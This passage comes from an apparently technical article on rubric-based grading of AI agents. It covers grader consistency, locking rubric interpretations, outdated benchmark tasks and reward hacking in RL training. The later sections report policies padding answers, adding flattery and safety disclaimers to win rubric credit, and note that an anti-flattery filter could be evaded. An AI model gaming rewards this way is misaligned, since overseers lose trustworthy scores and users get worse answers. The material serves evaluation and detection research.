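Marks can also vary when a team changes nothing. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra and colleagues had language models explore the code and then write rubrics for bug fixes. The researchers sampled 20 tasks for each of two rubric writers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and took five criteria from each task. GPT-5 then marked all 100 criteria from each writer five times.

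The mark changed at least once for 2% of the criteria that Sonnet 4.5 wrote and 9% of those that Qwen3-32B wrote. The same grader marked both sets, so the most likely explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote clearer criteria. But the difference is only seven criteria, and the five criteria for each task may be similar to one another, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote over 20 criteria per task on average. If the mark for each of 20 criteria independently has a 2% chance of changing over five runs, the chance that at least one mark changes is about one in three. Qwen3-32B wrote about half as many criteria. With ten criteria and a 9% chance for each, the same calculation gives about 61%.

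The second study, *SWE Atlas*, found even less variation. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each. It gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria, so its marks varied on about four. Three experts had already reviewed the rubrics and dropped any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous.

How much those four changes matter depends on how the marks are combined into a score. An answer in this part of *SWE Atlas* passes only if it meets every criterion, so one changed mark can turn a pass into a failure. If the score were instead the weighted share of criteria met, with 20 criteria of equal weight, the same change would move it by 0.05.

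Switching graders changed the marks much more than repeating the marking with the same grader. Raghavendra and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.983 between repeat runs of Opus 4.5, but ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of different graders (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4).

Variation can be higher than this. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 pairs, it gave the same mark on 71 of them, or 87%. The lower agreement could be due to Luna's temperature of 1.0 or to the datasets, which mostly rate work on several levels instead of as met or not met. The study also included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text. About 3% of Jev's met-or-not-met marks changed at least once over five passes through a set of chemistry answers.

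Studies like these measure random variation under one configuration. A team can use them to detect a provider's update only by repeating them later and comparing the results with the saved marks.

### Locking one reading of a rubric

Even with a complete record, the grader interprets the rubric again each time it marks something. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a system called RULERS, which has a language model interpret the rubric once and reuses that interpretation for every piece of work. One of their tests uses ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. Its official rubric describes each score in a short paragraph.

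First, a language model converts these paragraphs into a more detailed specification. For ASAP 2.0, the specification has four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language) and 20 checklist items, such as whether the essay states a clear position. It also includes score anchors, which describe what a trait looks like at different scores, and rules about what evidence each item requires. Software then computes a hash of the specification, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. RULERS uses the same specification for every essay.

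Next, the grader reads the specification and the essay, which the software has split into numbered sentences and paragraphs. It marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence. For a local matter such as a claim or a spelling mistake, it must copy the exact words from a numbered sentence, and a program checks that they appear there. For organisation, it can cite a paragraph. If no quotation could settle an item, the grader lowers its confidence or flags the essay for human review. The program can catch invented quotations, but it can't check whether a real one supports the mark.

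The software then adds up the marks within each trait. For example, a trait with five items marked 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 earns 6 of 10 possible points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

Finally, RULERS fits its scores to human ones using 200 labelled examples. A regression predicts the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals. A second step matches the distribution of predictions to that of the human scores, so an essay at the 70th percentile of the predictions gets the human score at the 70th percentile. Both steps then stay fixed.

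In the paper's worked example, a regression turns an essay's trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 into a final score of 4. The regression also uses the essay's length, which isn't one of the traits, so two essays with identical trait scores could get different final scores, and the locked checklist wouldn't show why. The hash doesn't cover the calibration, the grader or the sampling settings, so a matching hash doesn't prove that the reward is the same. A maintainer who borrows the idea should hash the full record.

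### Agreement with human scores

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four datasets with four graders. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On ASAP 2.0 it scored between 0.68 and 0.72 depending on the grader, while the best baseline for each grader scored between 0.42 and 0.56.

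It lost on SummHF, a set of summaries, to CheckEval, a baseline that turns criteria into checklist questions, with both Llama graders. CheckEval scored 0.26 against 0.21 with the smaller grader and 0.46 against 0.45 with the larger one. Two of the wins were by less than 0.01, both on WebNLG, a set of short texts written from structured data.

This main comparison favours RULERS, because it used 200 human scores for calibration and the baselines used none. The researchers therefore ran a control with GPT-4o-mini in which the baselines got the same calibration. They also removed parts of RULERS to see what each contributed:

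| Dataset | Direct scoring | Best baseline with calibration | RULERS | RULERS without locking | RULERS without evidence | RULERS without distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| DREsS (English learners' essays) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
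| WebNLG (texts from data) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

RULERS keeps a large lead on the two sets of essays, but its lead on the other two sets is no bigger than the standard error of about 0.03. With only 100 labelled summaries, it scored 0.34, behind the 0.37 for direct scoring with calibration. The lead on essays also needs some caution, because the baselines' calibration used only their final scores, while RULERS' calibration also used trait scores, confidence and essay length. The paper includes no test without length.

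Removing the lock lowered agreement with people by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets, but each drop is less than twice the standard error of the score without locking. Removing the distribution matching lowered agreement at least as much on every dataset. The experiment measures only agreement, so it doesn't show how much locking improves repeatability, which is the main reason for locking.

In a more relevant test, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the original rubric, a version in reverse order and a paraphrase. They report that agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable for RULERS and changed more for methods that rely directly on the rubric's text. The difference was smaller on WebNLG, whose rubric is short and simple. However, scores from two versions can agree equally well with human scores and still differ on the same essay. The paper defines instability as disagreement between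 scores from different versions, but for this test it reports only their agreement with human scores.

The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. Newer graders may gain less from a locked checklist if they already interpret rubrics more consistently. The experiments also cover only written text. A team that scores trajectories would need rules for using screenshots and actions as evidence, as well as human scores for calibration.

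### Locking in a mistake

The model that writes the locked specification can introduce errors when converting the rubric. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. Every conversion kept the intended traits and had 20 items, but the evidence requirements varied. For SummHF, the number of items that required a quotation from a sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two teams could therefore start from the same rubric and lock noticeably different checklists.

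One item in the three conversions for ASAP 2.0 had no support in the official rubric. If a team locked the version with that item, its grader would apply the item to every essay. The researchers also warn that if the original rubric is vague, incomplete or aimed at the wrong standard, RULERS may preserve its ambiguities.

Suppose a model converts the calendar criterion "every other event is as it was" into "no other event is missing". An agent deletes the dentist's appointment and accidentally moves a birthday to the next day. The grader finds the birthday in the calendar, cites it as evidence and marks the item as met. The hash matches, and five repeat runs agree. The lock preserves the mistaken reading just as it would the correct one, so the agent gets full credit for that item every time.

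## Judging what a change in software, domain or workflow requires

A complete record lets a maintainer check that the reward model hasn't changed, but it doesn't cover the apps in which the agent works. Suppose the maker of the calendar app releases an update with three new features. Edits save automatically, so the Save button is gone. Deleted events go to a trash folder for thirty days. Users can also restore events from that folder. Each feature affects the rubrics differently:

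| Change | Calendar example | Criteria that survive | Likely error | Smallest adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same result looks different on screen | Edits save automatically | Those that describe the result | False failure | Leave the rubric alone, or reword a criterion that names the old screen |
| Success has a new condition for some requests | Permanent deletion takes a second step | Those that don't depend on the new condition | False pass here; false failure if a stored answer is out of date | Add an instance-level criterion |
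| Success has a new condition for a whole family | Any deletion can end with an emptied trash folder | Those that don't depend on the new condition | False pass here | Revise the family's rubric |
| A new kind of task appears | Restore a deleted event | General ones, such as leaving other items alone | Mostly false pass | Add a family if the tasks are common |

A change in appearance tends to cause false failures because the grader can't find the sign it expects, even though the agent has done the work. For example, AdaptRubric's rubric for creating and editing warns against a last screen that still shows an unsaved form. If an update makes the app save forms automatically, a form that is still open may already be saved, and a grader that takes the warning literally may fail a good attempt.

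False passes are more likely with a new kind of task, because the general entry doesn't cover the mistakes specific to that task. For instance, an agent might restore a deleted event without its guest list and still pass. But if the router sends the task to the deletion family, the grader may fail a correct attempt, because that family's rubric counts the event's absence as success.

### The calendar rubric after the update

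The original rubric for deleting a dentist's appointment now works like this:

| Criterion | Weight | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment no longer appears in the calendar | 4 | Met once the appointment is in the trash, even if the user wanted it gone for good |
| Every other event is as it was | 3 | Probably met even if the agent empties the trash |
| The agent checked the event's date before deleting it | 2 | Still works |
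| The agent's closing message names the event it deleted | 1 | Still works, but a false claim of permanent deletion also passes |

If the user only asked to delete the appointment, moving it to the trash folder is probably harmless. The appointment is out of the calendar, and the user can restore it if deleting it was a mistake. The first criterion can stay as it is for these requests.

If the user asked for permanent deletion, an agent that leaves the appointment in the trash still earns 10 points out of 10. If the maintainer adds an instance-level criterion of weight 4 requiring that the appointment is not in the trash, the same attempt earns 10 out of 14, or about 0.71. That is still high for an attempt that didn't permanently delete the appointment, because the agent keeps the 4 points for clearing the calendar. If the maintainer instead rewords the first criterion for this task to cover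 both the calendar and the trash, the score drops to 0.6.

The second criterion has a more general problem. An agent can make sure the appointment is gone by emptying the trash, which also destroys every other event the user could have restored. The calendar itself looks untouched, so the grader would probably mark the criterion as met. Since an agent could do this on any deletion task, the maintainer should revise the family's rubric to protect other items in the trash as well, and test the revision before using it.

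These new criteria work only if the grader can see the trash folder. If the agent never opened the folder, no screenshot shows its contents, so the maintainer also has to capture them before and after the attempt.

A checking program could make the opposite mistake. If the app now keeps deleted events in its database with a deletion date, a program that searches the database for the appointment will still find it and mark every ordinary deletion as a failure.

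### Monitoring numbers for the update

The following numbers are invented. The agent handles 5,000 tasks in the month before the update and 5,000 in the month after. Each month, people check 100 randomly chosen verdicts from each group of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Share of tasks, before → after | False passes per 100 verdicts | False failures per 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or clean up | 20% → 19% | 3 → 12 | 4 → 4 |
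| Create or modify | 30% → 28% | 4 → 4 | 3 → 13 |
| General entry | 4% → 11% | 8 → 21 | 6 → 9 |
| All other families | 46% → 42% | 4 → 4 | 3 → 4 |

Weighted by the share of tasks, the error rate nearly doubles, from 7.3% to 14.5%. But a maintainer who watched only the agent's success rate would hardly notice, because the additional false passes and false failures almost cancel out. If the agent's true success rate stayed the same, the measured rate would move by only 0.3 percentage points.

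The breakdown is more informative. The false passes on deletions suggest the maintainer should look for events left in the trash or emptied folders. The false failures on edits suggest a problem with how the grader recognises a saved event. With 100 verdicts per group, a rise from 3 errors to 12 is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. A rise from 3 to 6 would be about one standard error.

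The general entry accounts for nearly a quarter of all errors after the update, although it handles only 11% of the tasks. If most of the new tasks it handles are requests to restore events, a new family is probably worthwhile. If they have little in common, one new rubric won't help much.

### OSWorld after fifteen months

In practice, a team that looks for outdated checks also finds checks that were wrong from the start. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, released in April 2024, tests agents on everyday computer tasks in Ubuntu and uses programs to check the results. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the lab reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 issues.

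Some of these issues came from changes in appearance. Websites altered their page structure, which broke checks that looked for particular elements, so the team checked web addresses instead or accepted approximate matches. Other changes affected the task itself. Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file, and booking tasks became invalid as their dates passed. Some checks had been wrong from the start. For example, the team had marked a task to customise the background in VS Code, a code editor, as impossible because nobody had thought of using an extension.

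XLANG Lab says that for genuinely faulty tasks it mostly changed only the checks, to preserve continuity with earlier scores. Epoch AI independently reviewed OSWorld and found that the update changed most task instructions as well as the checks. The two accounts may not conflict, since the lab's statement covers only the tasks it considered faulty. Still, someone who read only the lab's account could easily underestimate how much changed.

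Epoch AI also found that the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since that update. Of the 361 tasks it reviewed, about 10% relied on live web data and about 10% had serious errors. In one task, the agent has to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and the checking program looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, the program would fail even an agent that found the right hotel.

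Scores from the original and revised versions of OSWorld are not directly comparable. Correcting a check that rejected good work can raise an unchanged agent's score, and Epoch AI warns that this can look like progress. XLANG Lab reran agents on the revised tasks and asks users to compare new results with those reruns. But people often call the revised version "OSWorld" too, so a reader may not know which version produced a score. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is easier to tell apart. Epoch AI describes it as a separate, harder benchmark with 108 tasks and weighted checkpoints.

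OSWorld's checks are mostly programs, and a page redesign would probably break them more easily than it would break a language-model grader whose rubric describes the result. The grader doesn't have this advantage when the condition for success changes, as the calendar example shows.

### Live websites and expired tasks

Tasks on live websites can go out of date quickly. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. They then built a set of 300 tasks on 136 sites and promised to replace any that expired.

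The update log for *Online-Mind2Web*, the new task set, lists 36 replacements on 3 November 2025 and ten more by 2 January 2026. The maintainers changed 46 of the 300 tasks, or 15%, in two months. They replaced some because the sites had CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep bots out, and not because the tasks had expired. Three of the six tasks they had updated in April 2025 needed another update in November, so some tasks may be much less stable than others.

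The maintainers aim to keep each replacement task on the same site and at a similar length, and they add a date to its identifier. They say this ensures a fair comparison with earlier results, but tasks of similar length can still differ in difficulty. It would be safer to compare results on the 254 tasks that stayed the same between those dates, although the websites they use may have changed too.

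WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 sites, is not actively maintained by its creators. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that over 75 of its tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. To deal with outdated tasks, Browser Use removed 55 tasks, Skyvern 8 and Convergence 3, while Google and OpenAI removed an unknown number when they tested Project Mariner and Operator. Akkil and colleagues say that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed were difficult but not impossible. If its agent had failed all 55, its success rate on the full set would have been about 81% instead of the reported 89%.

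Researchers still use different subsets. *RMSWeb* (2026) uses 588 of the tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 536 and warns that its results are not comparable with results on the full set. *RMSWeb* tested all the models it ran in the same period, which makes comparisons within the paper fairer but doesn't help with comparisons to older scores.

Akkil and colleagues replaced fixed dates with relative ones, such as a hotel stay that starts 20 days after the test. This also keeps the difficulty steadier, because an agent may have to click through more months to reach a distant date. On their revised set of 535 tasks, Operator succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The gap doesn't measure the effect of outdated tasks alone, because the researchers also replaced easy tasks and required agents to use a particular website.

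Stored answers can also become outdated. *WebFovea* (2026) reports tests on 100 live-website tasks in which 13 reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. A grader that relied on these answers could mark correct work as wrong. The researchers suggest saving a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer, which would help a maintainer tell whether the site had changed or the answer had been wrong from the start.

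*PersonaTrail* (2026) describes a mostly automated way to tell a changed interface from an impossible task. Software replays recorded attempts on the live website, and the task stays in the benchmark if at least three of them reach their final pages. If fewer do, a language model tries the task with the correct target spelled out, and the task stays if the model succeeds. The researchers try to repair tasks that fail both tests. *WebCanvas* (2024) had already combined replays with human checks. But replays would not detect the problem with the calendar app. The old clicks would still remove the appointment from the calendar, so the replay would succeed even though the appointment was now in the trash.

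Some benchmarks try to reduce maintenance. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) evaluates the information an agent finds rather than the pages it visits, so a new layout matters less. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) avoids tasks tied to one date or website where possible, and lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks for regular manual checks. Its maintainers record each change as a new version and archive the old one, so old scores can still be interpreted even if they are not comparable with new ones.

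### Carrying a rubric into a new domain

A team that moves its agent into a new domain may find that most of its tasks are of a new kind. For *AdaRubric*, Liang Ding asked five experts to rate rubrics for 60 agent tasks in areas such as web use, software tools and coding. The ratings go from 1 to 5:

| Rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, fixed | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
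| Template for the domain, written by hand | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Generated from the task description | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Designed by experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The generic rubric covered helpfulness, safety and fluency, which suit a chatbot better than an agent. A general entry written for agents would probably score higher than 1.6 for completeness. The domain template is closer to one of AdaptRubric's family rubrics, and its completeness score is more than two-thirds of the way from the generic rubric's score to that of the experts' rubrics.

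The generated rubrics sometimes missed edge cases that the experts included, such as how an agent handles CAPTCHAs and rate limits. People learn about these obstacles by working with real websites, and the obstacles may not appear in a task description. In a separate review of 50 cases where the system's scores differed from human judgements, unstated domain conventions accounted for 28%.

The experts rated the rubrics, not the verdicts a grader reached with them. But a test on web tasks put the rubrics in the same order, with correlations with human rankings of 0.51 for a generic rubric, 0.65 for a domain template and 0.72 for generated rubrics. Two more refinements raised the last figure to 0.79.

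Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPRA*, derived criteria for data science from past attempts instead. Their agent entered competitions on Kaggle, a website that ranks entries by how well they predict hidden data. The researchers started with 38 easier competitions and five attempts at each. A language model read the attempts, along with the code and files they left behind, and noted 906 good and bad behaviours. It knew whether an attempt ranked near the top or bottom for that competition. The researchers kept the good behaviours of strong attempts and the mistakes of weak ones, 519 in total, and had the model group them into 17 criteria. With two more criteria that apply across attempts, this made a starting rubric of 19. (The paper calls each criterion a rubric.)

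A second agent checked the first one's work against these criteria and gave it feedback during the attempt. The results therefore show how useful the criteria were as guidance, and don't directly measure how accurate they would be as a reward. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts:

| Version | Easier competitions (38) | Harder competitions (54) |
|---|---|---|
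| No checking agent | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| 19 fixed criteria | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| 19 criteria plus changes for each task | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The fixed criteria helped about as much on the harder competitions, which included images, audio and molecular data, as on the mostly tabular ones they came from. Adapting the criteria added 4.3 points to the best attempt on the harder competitions and 1.7 on the easier ones. But choosing the best attempt requires Kaggle's scores, which a team wouldn't have in ordinary use. Adaptation added 1.9 points to the average attempt on the harder competitions.

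Each of the 19 criteria caught a failure in at least 24% of attempts at the harder competitions. Naik and colleagues argue that the criteria carried over because many mistakes, such as settling for the first model that works, come from the agent rather than the competition's subject. The new criteria often concerned the subject. In a competition about predicting earthquakes, for example, the checking agent added a criterion that the predicted time until an earthquake can't be negative.

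The checking agent added at least one criterion for 79% of the harder competitions and 51% of the easier ones, but not all of these competitions necessarily needed one. Across four runs, it added 177 criteria, revised one and removed none, and the researchers didn't measure whether each addition helped. A team could follow their example by keeping criteria about how an agent works and expecting to write new ones about the subject, but it would need to check that the additions are worth keeping.

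Writing new criteria can take a lot of work. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, had language models draft a separate rubric for each of 120 PowerPoint tasks. People still spent about 150 hours developing the rubrics, or 75 minutes per task. The criteria apply to the finished file, not the agent's clicks, so they should still work after a redesign of PowerPoint's menus.

A family rubric saves work only if it can be reused on enough similar tasks. If the calendar agent gets two requests a month to restore an event, a person could probably check both attempts in less time than it would take to write and test a new rubric.

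## Finding the failures that a fixed rubric misses

A rubric can also stop working when the app hasn't changed, because training changes the policy and the rubric doesn't penalize problems its criteria leave out. For example, one criterion requires the calendar agent's closing message to name the event it deleted. An agent that recounts every tap it made always earns this point, because it mentions the event somewhere. The user has to read a page of text to find out what happened, but training doesn't discourage such long messages because no criterion covers length.

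In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report that early in training, their model learned to raise its reward without giving better answers. They looked through answers with unusually high rewards, then wrote a filter that gave zero reward to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or contained self-praise, such as a note calling the answer "well-structured and comprehensive". They say that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they don't report a controlled comparison.

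Checking for unusually high rewards is easy, but it works best early, because once every answer contains the same flattery, none of them stands out. The filter looks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, so a policy could get around it by moving the compliment to the second.

### One grader to train, three to check

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward during training reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, which stayed fixed throughout. In each domain, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grading. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical marks and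 76% of science marks, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the training grader and the panel mark the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. They then looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

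exploitation rate = weight of new credit that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credit

A constructed example with the calendar rubric shows how it works:

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, step 100 | Training grader, step 125 | Panel models that mark it met, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The appointment no longer appears in the calendar | 4 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Every other event is as it was | 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
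| The agent checked the event's date before deleting it | 2 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| The agent's closing message names the event it deleted | 1 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |

The training grader's reward rises from 0.4 to 1. The new credit has a weight of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the panel unanimously rejects the date check, which has a weight of 2. The exploitation rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The closing message doesn't count as exploitation because one panel model accepts it. A majority vote would count it and raise the rate to 50%, so the unanimous rule is more cautious.

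The rate covers only what the policy has gained since the last checkpoint. If the grader still wrongly credits the date check at step 150, that credit is no longer new and isn't counted, so a falling rate doesn't mean the old false credit has gone. The rate also wouldn't be zero for a policy that had stopped changing, because its answers and the grader's marks vary between checkpoints. For both reasons, the trend is more informative than the level.

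### Results with a weak and a strong grader

| Domain | Exploitation rate with the weak grader | Exploitation rate with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. Some of the rise in that share could have come from the policy running out of real improvements, so that false ones made up more of the total. But the policy was still getting better at earning the weak grader's marks after it had stopped getting better at meeting the criteria. The weak grader's reward kept climbing until the end or close to it, while the panel's reward for the medical answers peaked at 0.38 at step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450.

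Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, provides a check that uses neither the training rubrics nor the panel. With the weak grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The policy lost 25% of its gain according to the paper's text, but about 19% according to the scores in its table.) With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. A team that watched only the weak grader's reward would have trained for 250 steps too long without seeing any sign of the decline.

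The remaining 15–28% with the strong grader is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from errors by the panel. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, all with macro-F1 scores of about 80 out of 100. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the evidence of grader error is much stronger for the weak grader. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

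They then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

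The most common grading mistake, at 33%, was crediting an answer that met only one of two joint requirements. For example, a criterion might require the agent to check a calendar event's date and time, and the grader might give credit when the agent checked only the date. A better grader would make this mistake less often, but the maintainer could also split the criterion in two. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether splitting helps.

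### A strong grader and worse answers

The strong grader nearly eliminated grading errors. To test whether other problems remained, the researchers compared answers from the policy trained with that grader in the medical run against the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

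The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper's results table, which leaves out ties, gives 86% and 82%. On 304 of the 432 prompts in that table (70%), the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

| Quality, without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
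| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger grader still helped. Across the paper's four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy beat the original model on only 37.6% of prompts.

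The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from these prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about being correct or leaving something out had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

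Longer answers also contained more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed when the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt. This suggests that the policy made more mistakes mostly because it made more claims. These findings are correlational, and the researchers list reweighting the criteria, adding negative ones and updating the rubric during training as future experiments.

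Rubrics can include criteria about what to avoid. The template that Gunjal and colleagues used to generate rubrics has a category for common mistakes and suggests a criterion on conciseness where brevity matters. But that criterion is in the optional category, which the template describes as "nice-to-have", so a policy could probably still earn a higher reward by padding its answers.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts. On 33% of them, the trained policy won when judges had the rubric and lost when they didn't, and its overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues see HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance, as part of the reason. That balance can explain why judges with the rubric rated the policy less favorably, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the policy never trained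 on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges didn't see them. The prompts themselves must account for some of the difference.

Rubric rewards don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on instruction-following prompts in which the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. A maintainer should track length, but can't tell from a change in length alone whether the answers got better or worse.

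### Biases of the rubric-free judges

There are good reasons to question the comparison's assumption that the rubric-free verdict is closer to real quality, because the prompt for the rubric-free judges isn't neutral. It names conciseness as one of the five qualities to rate, so padding lowers at least one rating by design. It also tells the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This quite closely matches how the trained policy's answers differ from the original model's. The judges could still weigh the qualities as they liked in the overall rating, but some of the gap may come from these instructions.

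The checks against human experts don't help here, because the experts marked individual criteria and never said which of two whole answers they preferred. A patient with a complicated question might want the more complete answer despite its length. The HealthBench results also support the trained policy, which scored clearly higher on the physicians' criteria, although those criteria too mostly reward what an answer contains.

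The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so using different judges can't explain the conflict. The researchers swapped the order of the answers and averaged the ratings, which rules out a simple preference for whichever answer comes first. Each model, taken separately, rated the trained policy higher for completeness and lower for correctness, conciseness and relevance, but the models could still share a bias.

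The safest interpretation is that the rubric and the rubric-free prompt reward different qualities, and that the rubric omits some that many users would care about. It is less certain that the trained policy is worse overall. A maintainer who gets the same result could show people 50 of the disputed pairs without saying which policy wrote which answer. If they prefer the original model's answer in 35 pairs, the result is nearly three standard errors from an even split. Rerunning the rubric-free judges without the sentence about long lists would also be worthwhile.

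A team can also test its detection methods. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers add a known bias to the rewards and then find the step at which the policy begins to exploit it. A monitoring method that misses a deliberately added bias will probably miss others too.

### Three diagnoses and a test for each

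A suspicious score can have quite different causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Calendar example | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader misapplies a criterion | The agent never opened the event, but the grader assumes it checked the date | Have a stronger grader or a person mark the same attempts against the same criterion | Use a better grader |
| The rubric lacks a criterion | The closing message recounts every tap | Compare old and new attempts with the rubric and without it, using the same strong judge | Write a new version of the rubric |
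| Every attempt meets a criterion | The agent always deletes the right event | Mark attempts that are known to fail the criterion | Usually none |

Testing the grader first makes sense because its mistakes can look like a missing criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, using the stronger grader removed more than half of the fall in overall quality, with the rubrics unchanged. The test should focus on new credit, where exploitation shows up. Everyone who marks an attempt needs the same screenshots. If careful people also disagree about whether an attempt meets the criterion, its wording is probably at fault, and a better grader won't help much.

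To find a missing criterion, the maintainer needs pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after, where the judge prefers the later attempt with the rubric but the earlier one without it. The maintainer can then read the judge's reasons and check whether a criterion covers each one. If the judge often cites long closing messages as a fault and no criterion mentions them, the rubric has a gap. If a criterion does mention them but has a weight of 1 out of 20, changing the weight may be enough. More accurate grading can't fix either problem, because even a perfect grader would apply the same criteria and weights.

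A criterion that everyone meets looks useless, but it may be working perfectly. Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, helps explain this. In its standard two-parameter form, the chance that an attempt meets a criterion is

P(met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the quality of the attempt, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better attempts from worse ones. Suppose a is 2. An attempt whose quality equals the difficulty meets the criterion half the time. If training raises the quality by three units, the chance rises to 99.8%, and a small difference in quality between two attempts changes that chance only about a hundredth as much as before. The values of a and b are the same, but the policy has moved beyond the range of quality where the criterion is informative.

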